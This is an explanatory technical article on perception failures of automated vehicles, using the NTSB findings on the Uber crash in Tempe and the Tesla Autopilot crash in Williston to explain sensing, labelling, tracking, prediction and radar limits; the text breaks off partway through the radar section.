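# Perception failures of self-driving cars: pedestrians pushing bicycles and white trucks against the sky

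## The two crashes and how a car perceives the road

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns signals from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of the objects around the car, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". The car relies on that list to respond to other road users. Perception fails when a real object is missing from the list or has the wrong label. Writers on the subject often cite the same two fatal American crashes as if both showed the same kind of error.

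On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck towing a white refrigerated trailer turned left across its lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone. Autopilot, Tesla's set of driver-assistance features, was steering and controlling the speed, while the driver was responsible for watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

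On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. An experimental system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed and installed was driving the car. A 44-year-old operator sat alone in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), her job was to watch both the road and the system and to take over in an emergency.

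The NTSB investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can compel manufacturers to recall cars.

### From sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 150 metres ahead of a car doing 45 mph. At about 20 metres a second, the car will reach that spot in roughly seven and a half seconds. In that time, information about the pedestrian has to pass through a series of stages, each of which works only with the output of the stage before.

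The car's sensors first collect data about the road. A camera records light as an image, a grid of brightness and colour values. It gives finer detail than the other common sensors and can pick up the colour of a traffic light, but the image contains no distances. Software has to estimate them, for instance by comparing the views of two cameras mounted side by side.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light takes two thirds of a microsecond to travel to an object 100 metres away and back. The sensor uses these timings to build a cloud of points that traces the surfaces around the car. Darkness affects lidar little because it supplies its own light. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It also uses the shift in the returning wave's frequency to measure the closing speed, which is how fast the gap to the object is shrinking. Radar has a long range and works well in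 darkness and rain, but its picture is coarse, and a person walking straight across the road adds almost nothing to the closing speed.

The Uber Volvo had all of these sensors. The NTSB lists one roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eleven cameras, and eight radars that alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wider one reaching 65 metres. At 45 mph, a car covers 180 metres in about nine seconds and 100 metres in about five.

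Detection uses these raw signals to estimate where objects are. With lidar, software can partly do this by grouping points that rise above the ground, regardless of what they belong to. With camera images, it usually uses a learned detector.

Developers train a neural network to recognize pedestrians from examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They collect many images in which people have drawn a box around each road user and labeled it. The network is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, and it produces its own boxes and labels for each training image. A training program measures how far these are from the human ones and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network also produces good boxes and labels for new images, at least for those that resemble the training images.

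Given a new image, the detector outputs candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every label on the developers' list. One box might score 0.62 for pedestrian, 0.21 for bicycle and 0.04 for vehicle. These scores cannot be assumed to be probabilities, because training does not guarantee that 62% of the boxes scoring 0.62 for pedestrian contain a pedestrian.

Many candidates are false, such as a shadow or a mailbox that looks slightly like a person. Developers therefore set a confidence threshold, and the software drops every box that scores below it. At a threshold of 0.5, the software keeps the candidate above but drops a pedestrian in dark clothes who scores 0.4, and the later stages never receive that detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would keep the pedestrian, but also many mailboxes. For a given detector, then, reducing misses increases false alarms. To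 reduce both, developers need a better detector or more information, for example from a second kind of sensor.

Classification gives each detected object a label. A camera network usually detects and classifies objects in the same pass, so an object that resembles nothing on the list of labels can score low on all of them and go undetected. Where a car has several kinds of sensor, the software can combine their outputs, which is called sensor fusion. Uber's system fused lidar, radar and camera data, with priority rules that favoured some sensors over others and newer observations over older ones. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", the label for anything unknown.

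A labelled detection describes an object at a single moment. Tracking matches detections of the same object from successive moments and stores its past positions as a tracking history, which the software uses to calculate speed and direction. A usable speed needs several detections in a row, because a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and the box around a person can easily wobble by that much from one image to the next. With only one detection, the software has a position for the object but no estimate of its motion, unless radar has supplied a closing speed.

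Path prediction combines the label, the tracking history and a map to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software used the label to assign the object a goal. An object labeled "vehicle" in a travel lane, for example, would generally get the goal of driving along that lane with the traffic. The software then combined the goal with the object's past positions to generate several possible paths, and updated them as new positions came in. In such a system, the same cluster of lidar points in the same place can have very different predicted paths depending on whether it is labeled a vehicle or a pedestrian.

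Planning software uses objects' predicted paths and the intended route to choose the car's path and speed. Uber's vehicle had a stored, detailed map of its route and kept checking its position by matching sensor data against that map. If an object's predicted path crossed the car's, the software was supposed to change the plan, usually gradually enough to keep the ride smooth.

The brakes turn the planned deceleration into force at the wheels. From 45 mph, firm braking at 7 metres per second squared stops a car in about 29 metres, so with the pedestrian 150 metres ahead, the car could drive on for about six seconds and still stop in time. Computers run all the earlier stages many times a second, so slow computing is unlikely to explain why a car fails to brake for an object that has been in range that long.

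Many cars also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent, whether or not any other automation is on. Some developers now train one large network to handle several stages, which makes the intermediate results harder to inspect. The car still has to detect an object, predict its movement and slow down for it.

### A miss, a misclassification and a failure to act

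A car can hit a pedestrian on an open road because its object list has no entry for her, because the entry has the wrong label, or because the entry is right but no later part of the system responds to it.

After a miss, the later stages cannot track the object or predict its path, and nothing prompts them to brake for it. Williston looks like a miss because the NTSB found no record that the Tesla's automation had identified the truck. Misses are also hard to investigate. An object that never reached the list leaves no entries in the car's log, and investigators cannot tell from this gap alone whether the sensors picked up nothing or the software discarded a weak signal.

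When the system misclassifies an object, it still has the object's position, so a planner that avoids anything solid in its lane may steer around a bicycle labeled "vehicle". Most of the danger comes from prediction, because a wrong label leads to a wrong forecast of how the object will move. In Tempe, the Uber system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but the NTSB found that it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian.

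A car can perceive the road perfectly and still fail to act. Its planner may have a rule that delays hard braking until a detection has lasted for some time, or its designers may have left emergencies to the human in the driver's seat. Better cameras and more training images would not fix either problem.

News reports on Tempe tended to run these failures together. KPBS (2019) reported that the SUV "did not recognize her as a jaywalking pedestrian", which readers could easily take to mean that the sensors never detected her. Smart Cities Dive wrote that the vehicle "wasn't programed to react to jaywalkers", which sounds like a failure to act, but it also reported the early detection and the changing labels. Neither outlet invented anything. The failures are hard to separate partly because one crash can involve more than one of them, as Tempe did. When the Uber software finally computed that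 a collision was imminent, its design left the emergency to the operator.

The distinction matters most to the engineers who have to fix the car. If the car missed an object, they can use better sensors, more varied training images or a lower detection threshold. If it misclassified the object, they can change the tracking and prediction software so that a wrong label does less harm. If it perceived the object but failed to act, they can change the braking rules or the arrangements for the human supervisor.

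### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

The danger of a perception failure also depends on who is there to catch it, and the two cars differed in this. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels don't cover AEB, because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role.

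Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 driver-assistance system, a type that can steer and control speed at the same time. Its cruise control held a set speed and slowed the car behind slower traffic, while Autosteer kept the car in its lane. NHTSA stresses on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that a human using such a system must remain "fully engaged in the driving task at all times".

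NHTSA and SAE call systems at levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems (ADS). A mature ADS does the whole driving task without a driver's involvement within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light its developers designed it for. Uber's system was an ADS still in development, and the NTSB put its intended level at 4. It changed lanes, overtook, turned and stopped at traffic lights by itself. Uber restricted it to routes the company had already mapped, speeds of up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, but set no limits on light, so its rules allowed testing at night. The operator was there because the system was unfinished. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal.

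Both cars had a human supervisor, but for different reasons. Tesla sold Autopilot as an aid to the driver. A Level 2 system like Autopilot can have large gaps in its perception and still work as designed, because the driver is expected to catch what it misses. The driver keeps that role even when he neglects it, because SAE International defines its levels by what each actor is expected to do. Uber was developing a car that would drive without an operator, so similar gaps were faults it would have to fix before it could remove the operator.

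In 2017 the NTSB itself mixed the two categories when it described the Williston Tesla as having a "Level 2 automated driving system". Two years later it was stricter, and objected to the public calling production cars "self-driving", since none on American roads at the time fitted the description.

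## How changing labels hid a pedestrian's movement in Tempe

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave investigators the Volvo's log and a playback of its sensor data. The NTSB used these to work out how the software had labelled Elaine Herzberg at each moment and where it had expected her to go. The board's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the timeline, and its final report gives it with more exact speeds. The Volvo had eleven cameras (the *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the total as ten but lists eleven), and the near-range ones were not in use at the time. The software logged no sensor or system fault on the trip.

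In the table below, each label and predicted path holds until the next row.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the Volvo's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the Volvo's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the Volvo's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the Volvo |
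| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the Volvo's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the Volvo's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its way; the software registers an emergency |
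| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Unchanged; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new label | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | No new label | The operator brakes |

The Volvo had begun to slow by 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. The software did not plan to brake for Herzberg until 0.2 seconds before impact, and the data do not show whether this braking began before the operator took over.

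Some accounts of the crash list the labels in a different order. In its *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, the NTSB wrote that the software had classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and had detected the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. The later timeline corrected both this order and the 1.3-second figure.

Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb, and the Volvo was about 107 metres away in the right lane. According to the NTSB, she had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact. Based on the lane widths in the final report, the edge of that lane was about 6 metres from the median, so she had covered about 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walk of a little over 1.7 metres per second. At that pace she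 would have reached the edge of the Volvo's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software first recorded an object partly in the car's path.

A straight line would have been a good forecast of the pedestrian's path. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting her for a second, long enough to show which way she was walking and roughly how fast. The car was still about 80 metres away, and with firm braking a car can stop from 45 mph in about 29 metres.

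### Starting again with every new label

Whenever Uber's software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history and predicted a path as if the object had just appeared.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A pedestrian steps off the left kerb at about 1.5 metres per second. A car is approaching in a lane that begins 6 metres from the kerb and is 3.5 metres wide, and it will reach the pedestrian's path in 5 seconds. The sensors measure the pedestrian's position every half second, with small errors. The software calculates the pedestrian's speed from the oldest and newest positions it still has.

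| Time (s) | Distance from kerb (m) | Label | Speed with history kept (m/s) | Speed with history wiped at each new label (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | Vehicle | None yet | None yet |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Other | 1.6 | None |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | Vehicle | 1.5 | None |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | Vehicle | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | Other | 1.5 | None |
| 2.5 | 3.7 | Bicycle | 1.5 | None |

If the software keeps the walker's history, it has a good estimate of their speed after one second, even if every label is wrong. At 1.5 metres per second, the walker will move from 1.5 to 7.5 metres in the next four seconds and be well inside the car's lane just as the car arrives. The car has four seconds to brake.

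With the same measurements, software that wipes the history whenever the label changes has only one position after 2.5 seconds, 3.7 metres from the kerb, and no speed. An object that stays there is 2.3 metres clear of the lane, so the car does not need to slow down for it. The software can calculate a speed at 1.5 seconds, because the label has stayed the same for long enough, but it loses that speed when the label next changes.

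In the Tempe log, the radar estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history or known velocity. It discarded her history again at 4.2 seconds, several times between 3.8 and 2.7, and at 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2. Between these resets, she had sometimes moved too little for the software to have much evidence of her direction. For example, it classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds and predicted a path along the left lane at 2.5. She had moved about 17 centimetres sideways in that time, and ordinary measurement error can be nearly as large.

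The rule makes sense when a label changes because the tracker has jumped from one object to another. If it jumped from a moving car to a person standing behind it, for example, the car's old positions would give the person a false speed. But the rule works only if labels rarely change for any other reason, and here the software kept changing the label of a single object that it was tracking continuously. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said at the board's meeting on the crash that the system had "waffled" between labels, Transport Topics reported.

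The software recomputed the pedestrian's path from scratch each time it relabelled her. The safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2019) argued in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, that it therefore could have no rule that "whatever we think it is", it is moving into the car's way. He thought a decent process for identifying hazards would have caught this before the car went on the road. That seems right, since an engineer could find the problem with only the design and an example like the one above.

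### Where the software expected each kind of object to go

Losing the history mattered more because the labels alone led to poor forecasts. Uber's software generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane with the traffic. Herzberg was in the left through lane or approaching it for most of the sequence, so under both labels the software predicted that she would move up the road alongside the Volvo, never that she would cross in front of it.

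The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", because it had not identified the object and could not infer where it might be heading. It treated the object's current position as fixed and ignored the object unless that position was directly in the car's path. This caused problems even when the label did not change. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar's label for Herzberg stayed "other". She walked about 1.7 metres in that second, but the software still predicted that she would stay where she was.

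At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again labelled Herzberg "other" and so treated her as stationary, this time partly in the Volvo's lane. It planned to steer to the right of her, but she was walking to the right, into the gap that the plan relied on. The plan remained valid for two more readings. At 1.2 seconds, the software changed the label back to "bicycle" and predicted a path fully in the Volvo's lane, and there was no longer room to steer around her. The software now registered an emergency, for which Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second.

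When a pedestrian was near a crosswalk, the software could assign them the goal of crossing. Elsewhere it assigned no explicit goal and relied on the pedestrian's observed velocity. It therefore predicted that someone would cross mid-block only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian for long enough to use that velocity.

The NTSB counted the missing goal among the reasons the software could not predict Herzberg's path. But on the board's timeline, this rule never applied, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. It would have mattered if, for example, her label had changed from "bicycle" to "pedestrian" two seconds before impact. The change would have erased her history and the new label would have given her no goal, so the correct label would at first have been no more useful than "other".

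Uber's software could recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but Uber had not programmed it to expect that such a person might cross. In the analysis part of its final report, the NTSB wrote that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" and only lacked a goal of jaywalking to give them. Many readers have instead taken the crosswalk rule to mean that the system could not recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks. Mark Harris reported this in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* in November 2019. The NTSB's wording invites this reading, since both of its reports say that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But the analysis fits the design better, because the software had a rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians away from crosswalks, which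 would be pointless if it could never label anyone a pedestrian there. Beene and Levin's *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers", which is half right because the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks.

This omission was hard to excuse. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's training course for operators also included jaywalkers, simulated with motorised dummies on a closed track. At the crash site, red brick paving on the median looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet (116 metres) to the north.

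### Did the car see her?

People often sum up the crash by saying that the car did not see Herzberg, or that it took her for a bicycle.

The idea that the car failed to detect the pedestrian took hold before the NTSB had published any data. In *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, Kohli and Chadha (2018) called it "shocking and still unknown" why Uber's systems had not detected her. They ran four detectors on the dashcam video that circulated after the crash. Two neural networks, YOLO and RetinaNet, found her about 0.9 seconds before impact. An older method that looks for the outlines of people found her one frame later and produced many false detections, and a third network found her only 0.2 seconds before impact.

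That experiment measured how well detectors could find the pedestrian in a poor video. The two best detectors found her only one frame after her full silhouette appeared, so they could hardly have been faster. The Volvo's software did not depend on that video, and it did detect her. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar detected her at about 100 metres, roughly the range the NTSB gives for that lidar.

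In May 2018, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a report that Uber blamed the software that decides whether to avoid an object. The log supports this explanation only for the end of the sequence, when the braking rules mattered. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, path prediction had given the planning software nothing to avoid.

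Many accounts emphasize darkness and clothing, but the NTSB's view of the visibility changed. Its *Preliminary Report* described a pedestrian in dark clothing on a stretch of road that the streetlights did not directly illuminate. By the final report, investigators had visited the site at the same time of night and found the visibility considerably better than in the video. Police had found five of the six nearby streetlights working, and the nearest stood 14 metres before the point of impact. The NTSB concluded that the lights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough for the operator to see her.

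Tempe police also tested how far away a driver could see a pedestrian at the site. Four days after the crash, an officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood on the road with a bicycle while another officer drove the crash car towards the spot. The driver could see the figure from 637 feet (194 metres). The test conditions made the figure easier to spot, because the driver was going at 5 mph and was looking for a pedestrian. But 194 metres is nearly twice the distance at which the radar first detected Herzberg.

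Herzberg was wearing white shoes, blue jeans and a dark coat, and the bicycle was red. It had reflectors on the stem and pedals and a small headlight that appeared to be on, but they all pointed along the bicycle, at right angles to the approaching car. The wheels had no side reflectors. US rules require them on new bicycles sold for road use, but this one was not new, and investigators could not find out when she had got it.

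Lighting matters for a human eye or a camera, but radar and lidar both detected Herzberg without help from the streetlights. The dark may still have contributed to the wrong labels. In the recording from the automated system's forward camera, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, and the NTSB attributes every label after the first to lidar. For more than three seconds, the software probably had to classify a person beside a bicycle mostly from a sparse cloud of laser points. A clear image might have helped the software settle on a label sooner, though the NTSB drew no such conclusion. Uber's training data for people pushing bicycles may also have contributed.

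Saying that the car took her for a bicycle is more accurate, but the software used that label for only about 2.3 of the 5.6 seconds, all near the end. For the first three seconds, when the car could have stopped comfortably, the label was "vehicle" or "other".

"Bicycle" was also the least harmful of the three labels. There was a bicycle there, and the software was using this label when it finally detected the emergency. If it had labelled her a bicycle from 5.2 seconds onwards, then by 4.2 seconds it would have had a full second of positions showing steady movement to the right and almost none up the road. The software used both the goal and the past positions to predict paths, so at least one of those paths might well have run into the Volvo's lane. This is only an inference from the design, and there is some evidence against it, because both times a label first held for more than one reading,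 at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software predicted travel along the lane. But it had at most 0.3 seconds of history to weigh against the lane-following goal, and a longer history could have changed the result. A steady "other" would not have helped, because the software treated such objects as static however long it had tracked them.

### Uber's changes and its simulation

Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018 with different prediction software. According to the NTSB, the new version predicted an object's possible paths from all its previous positions, even if its label had changed. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk. Uber also changed how the system combined sensor data. The NTSB does not mention a separate change for objects labelled "other", but software that uses every object's past positions would presumably no longer treat a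 moving unknown object as static.

NTSB investigators asked how the changes would have affected the crash. Uber ran a simulation using the sensor data from that night and its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new software detected Herzberg and correctly labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. In the simulation, the software then predicted that she would cross into the Volvo's path and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the crash.

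The braking figure is plausible. A car at 45 mph can stop in the remaining 76 metres or so by slowing at around 2.6 metres per second squared, far below the limit of 7 that Uber set for its software. Braking this early does not require the emergency rules that failed on the night of the crash.

The simulation is weak evidence, though, that Uber repaired its path prediction. Uber ran it on its own software, and the NTSB reported the result as the company's statement. The September version contained "other changes" besides the ones the NTSB described, and it labeled Herzberg correctly, which the original software never did. With a correct and steady "pedestrian" label, even the old rules might have predicted a crossing path from her observed velocity. The simulation therefore cannot show whether keeping the history would have been enough while the labels were still changing. Uber could have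 tested that by adding the new history rule to the old software and rerunning the same data, but the NTSB reports no such test. The engineers also knew this crash in detail by September, and a system usually does better on a case its developers have studied than on a new one.

### Unstable labels in other systems

Other developers' systems change their labels too. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happened in a public dataset of 1,118 hours of driving by cars from Lyft's Level 5 self-driving division. The most likely label changed for 2.1% of road users and objects while the car was observing them. Most changes were between "unknown" and a known label, much like the switching between "other" and "vehicle" in Tempe, but 14,500 objects went from one known label to another. Distance was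 not the only cause, since in one scene the software labelled a pedestrian waiting to cross right next to the self-driving car as a car.

One remedy is to smooth the labels by using the most common label from the last few readings. Ivanovic and colleagues tried this with a half-second window, but it corrected only 1 to 3% of the cases because most wrong labels lasted longer. It would have done little in Tempe, where "other" lasted 1 second and "bicycle" lasted 1.1 seconds. A longer window would catch more errors, but the software would also take longer to accept a correct new label.

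*NextStop* (2025) describes a tracker for lidar data that uses a longer vote and, unlike Uber's software, keeps an object's past positions even when its label changes. The tracker predicts each object's next position from its last position and speed, matches new detections to those predictions, and updates the position and speed. It then gives the object the most common label among all the detections matched to it, so a single odd label changes nothing. In Tempe such a vote could not have produced "pedestrian", because no reading had that label, but the software would still have had Herzberg's speed.

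Ivanovic and colleagues proposed a different remedy. Prediction software usually receives only the most likely label, so if an object is 51% likely to be a bicycle and 49% likely to be a pedestrian, the software treats it as a bicycle. Their method passes on the probabilities of all the labels, so the predictor can allow for both kinds of movement. This works only if the probabilities reflect real uncertainty. In the Lyft data, the top label averaged more than 90% probability even though the labels sometimes changed, so the researchers collected a second dataset in Tokyo, with less confident labels, to test their method properly.

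Since 2018, developers have also moved away from hand-written goals like Uber's. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) surveys neural networks that learn from recorded traffic how road users move. Such networks now dominate the large benchmarks for path prediction. They can learn that people cross mid-block if the recordings contain enough examples. But many of them use each road user's past positions as a main input, so they too depend on a tracker that keeps this history intact.

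Developers can test for unstable labels before a car goes on the road. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to motivate a requirement that a new object must get a label within one second and keep it until the object disappears. Software can check this in recorded data. If the requirement is too strict, developers can instead require the right label in, say, four frames out of five. In a short clip from KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, the researchers found that a detector labelled a cyclist correctly in two frames and as a pedestrian in the next.

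In the Tempe log, the software breaks the strict version of the requirement 1.4 seconds after first detecting Herzberg, when it changes her label from "other" to "vehicle". Most perception tests score each frame separately and would not count the change itself as an error. But if "other" counts as a label, software that labeled her "other" throughout would have met the requirement, and under Uber's rules it would still have predicted that she was standing still.

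## Why a trailer across the road was not detected

Uber's log let investigators follow every label the software gave Elaine Herzberg. The Tesla's records from the Williston crash contain nothing comparable about the truck, which was almost 22 metres long and crossed the road in daylight. Several explanations for the failure to detect it have circulated since 2016. The best known is that the white trailer blended into the bright sky.

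### The last ten seconds at Williston

US-27A is straight for several miles around the intersection, but a car coming from the west passes over a crest 1,132 feet (345 metres) before it. The NTSB calculated that at the Tesla's speed of 74 mph, the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed the agency's investigation, gives at least seven seconds.

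The truck was in the Tesla's way for a much shorter time, because it first had to cross a median about 60 feet wide. The Tesla hit the truck 45 feet behind its front bumper. The truck's speed is unknown, because its engine computer no longer held the relevant data after the truck was moved the next day. At 10 mph, its front would have reached the Tesla's path about 3.1 seconds before impact, and at 15 mph about 2.1 seconds, when the Tesla was roughly 70 to 100 metres away. Firm braking from 74 mph takes about 78 metres, so even a system that reacted only once the truck was in the lane could have stopped the car or greatly reduced its speed.

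Autopilot's cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times on that trip, but it detected none in the last 95 seconds. It held the car at 74 mph until the impact. The car also had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle ahead, and automatic emergency braking (AEB). According to the NTSB, both were switched on, but neither activated. The driver was not paying attention and did not brake or steer.

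Tesla gave the NTSB 53 kinds of recorded data covering the 42 hours before the crash. They included the car's speed, steering angle, pedal positions and distance to any vehicle ahead. These entries record what the system did, but not what each sensor detected. Investigators also recovered camera images from the car's memory card, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event, so the NTSB had no image of the trailer from the car's camera. The NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the data because no commercial tool could read them.

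### What the companies and investigators said

Tesla made the crash public at the end of June 2016, in a statement that Traffic Technology Today reprinted. The company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology* quoted the phrase. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) went further and reported that the camera had "failed to distinguish" the trailer from the sky. Tesla had described the scene and said that the car had not noticed the trailer, but left readers to infer the cause.

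Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the radar filters out anything that looks like an overhead road sign, so that the car does not brake for signs. Mobileye, which supplied the car's image-processing chip, said that emergency braking systems of that generation were meant to prevent rear-end collisions and were not designed to respond to a vehicle crossing from the side.

The NTSB similarly found in 2017 that the Tesla's automation "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing its path.

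These explanations can all be true. Tesla and Musk described how the sensors handled this trailer, while Mobileye and the NTSB described what engineers had built the system to do. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If the bright sky was decisive, the same car would have braked for a dark trailer, or for a white one in duller light. If the system's design was decisive, the car would have hit a crossing truck of any colour at any time of day. On the day the news broke, Robohub's *Man dies while driven by Tesla Autopilot* (2016) mentioned both the white truck against a bright sky and the unusual sight of a truck crossing a highway.

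According to NHTSA, Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip classified objects using a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, so it would not have classified the side of a trailer as a true target. NHTSA also reported that the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing the road.

### How a white trailer can disappear from an image

A camera can separate an object from its background only if the two differ in brightness or colour. For brightness, the usual measure is contrast:

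contrast = (brightness of object − brightness of background) ÷ brightness of background

If the sky has a brightness of 80 and a trailer 120, the contrast is 0.5 and the trailer's outline is easy to find. If the trailer's brightness is 82, the contrast is only 0.025. Random variation between neighbouring pixels can be about that large, so the outline may be lost.

A large difference can also vanish if the scene is too bright for the sensor. Each pixel can record only a limited amount of light during an exposure, and any light beyond that limit is lost. This is called saturation. In the invented example below, the sensor's maximum is 100.

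| | Actual brightness | Recorded value | Recorded value with half the exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| White trailer | 150 | 100 | 75 |
| Dark car in the shade | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Contrast between trailer and sky | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

At the longer exposure, the trailer and the sky are the same white in the image. The edge between them is not recorded, so software cannot find it. Halving the exposure restores the edge but leaves the dark car with a value of only 2, which noise could hide. A camera that must also show dark asphalt and shaded cars may therefore let part of the sky saturate. Many car cameras combine long and short exposures to reduce this problem.

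Saturation of this kind can occur without glare, which is strong light entering the camera directly. Glare is an unlikely explanation for the Williston crash, which happened at 4:36 p.m., when the sun was high and behind the eastbound Tesla. A witness who was following the truck west, toward the sun, told investigators that glare was not a problem.

The sun's position partly supports Tesla's explanation and partly weakens it. The sun was shining on the side of the trailer that faced the car, which would have made a white surface very bright and more likely to saturate the camera's sensor. But a clear sky is usually darker on the side away from the sun, so if the camera had not saturated, the trailer would probably have stood out as brighter than the sky behind it.

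The slope of the road also affects how much of the trailer was against the sky. The Tesla was driving down a grade of about 2.15%, so 100 metres before the intersection, the road was about 2 metres higher than at the intersection. If the camera was 1.4 metres above the road and the trailer's roof was 4.1 metres high, which are ordinary figures, the camera was higher than the roof until the car was about 125 metres away. Until then, the whole truck would have appeared below the horizon, against the ground. About a third of the trailer's side would have risen above the horizon at 80 metres, and about 60% at 40 metres. Any trees behind the trailer would have hidden some of the sky.

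This rough calculation is consistent with Tesla's explanation, because the truck was in the car's lane only during those last 100 metres or so. But the trailer's lower edge, its wheels and the shadow beneath it would still have been against the road, and a detector trained on the sides of trailers could have used them. The EyeQ3's training images showed the backs of vehicles, so it might have missed the trailer even in an unsaturated image.

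### Why a crossing truck looks stationary to radar

The colour of a trailer and the brightness of the sky do not affect radar. The Model S had a forward radar, and a trailer is large and metal-framed, so it should reflect radio waves well. The difficulty comes from how radar separates moving vehicles from everything else along a road.

Radar measures closing speed from the frequency shift of the reflected signal, which is 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the closing speed, *f* the transmitted frequency and *c* the speed of light. For a 77 GHz radar, the kind on the Model S, a closing speed of 74 mph (33 metres per second) raises the frequency by about 17 kHz.

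Only motion along the beam changes the frequency. Suppose that a car is travelling at speed *v* and a truck is crossing at right angles towards the car's path at speed *u*. If the truck appears at an angle *θ* to one side of the car's heading, then:

closing speed = *v* cos *θ* + *u* sin *θ*

For an object straight ahead, *θ* is zero, so cos *θ* is 1 and sin *θ* is 0. The term for the truck's speed is therefore zero, and the closing speed equals the car's speed. The radar software subtracts the closing speed from the car's speed to find how fast the object is moving along the road. The table gives the results for a car travelling at 74 mph.

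| Object straight ahead | Closing speed (mph) | Object's speed along the road (mph) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car driving the same way at 60 mph | 14 | 60 |
| Truck crossing at 11 mph | 74 | 0 |
| Road sign or bridge | 74 | 0 |

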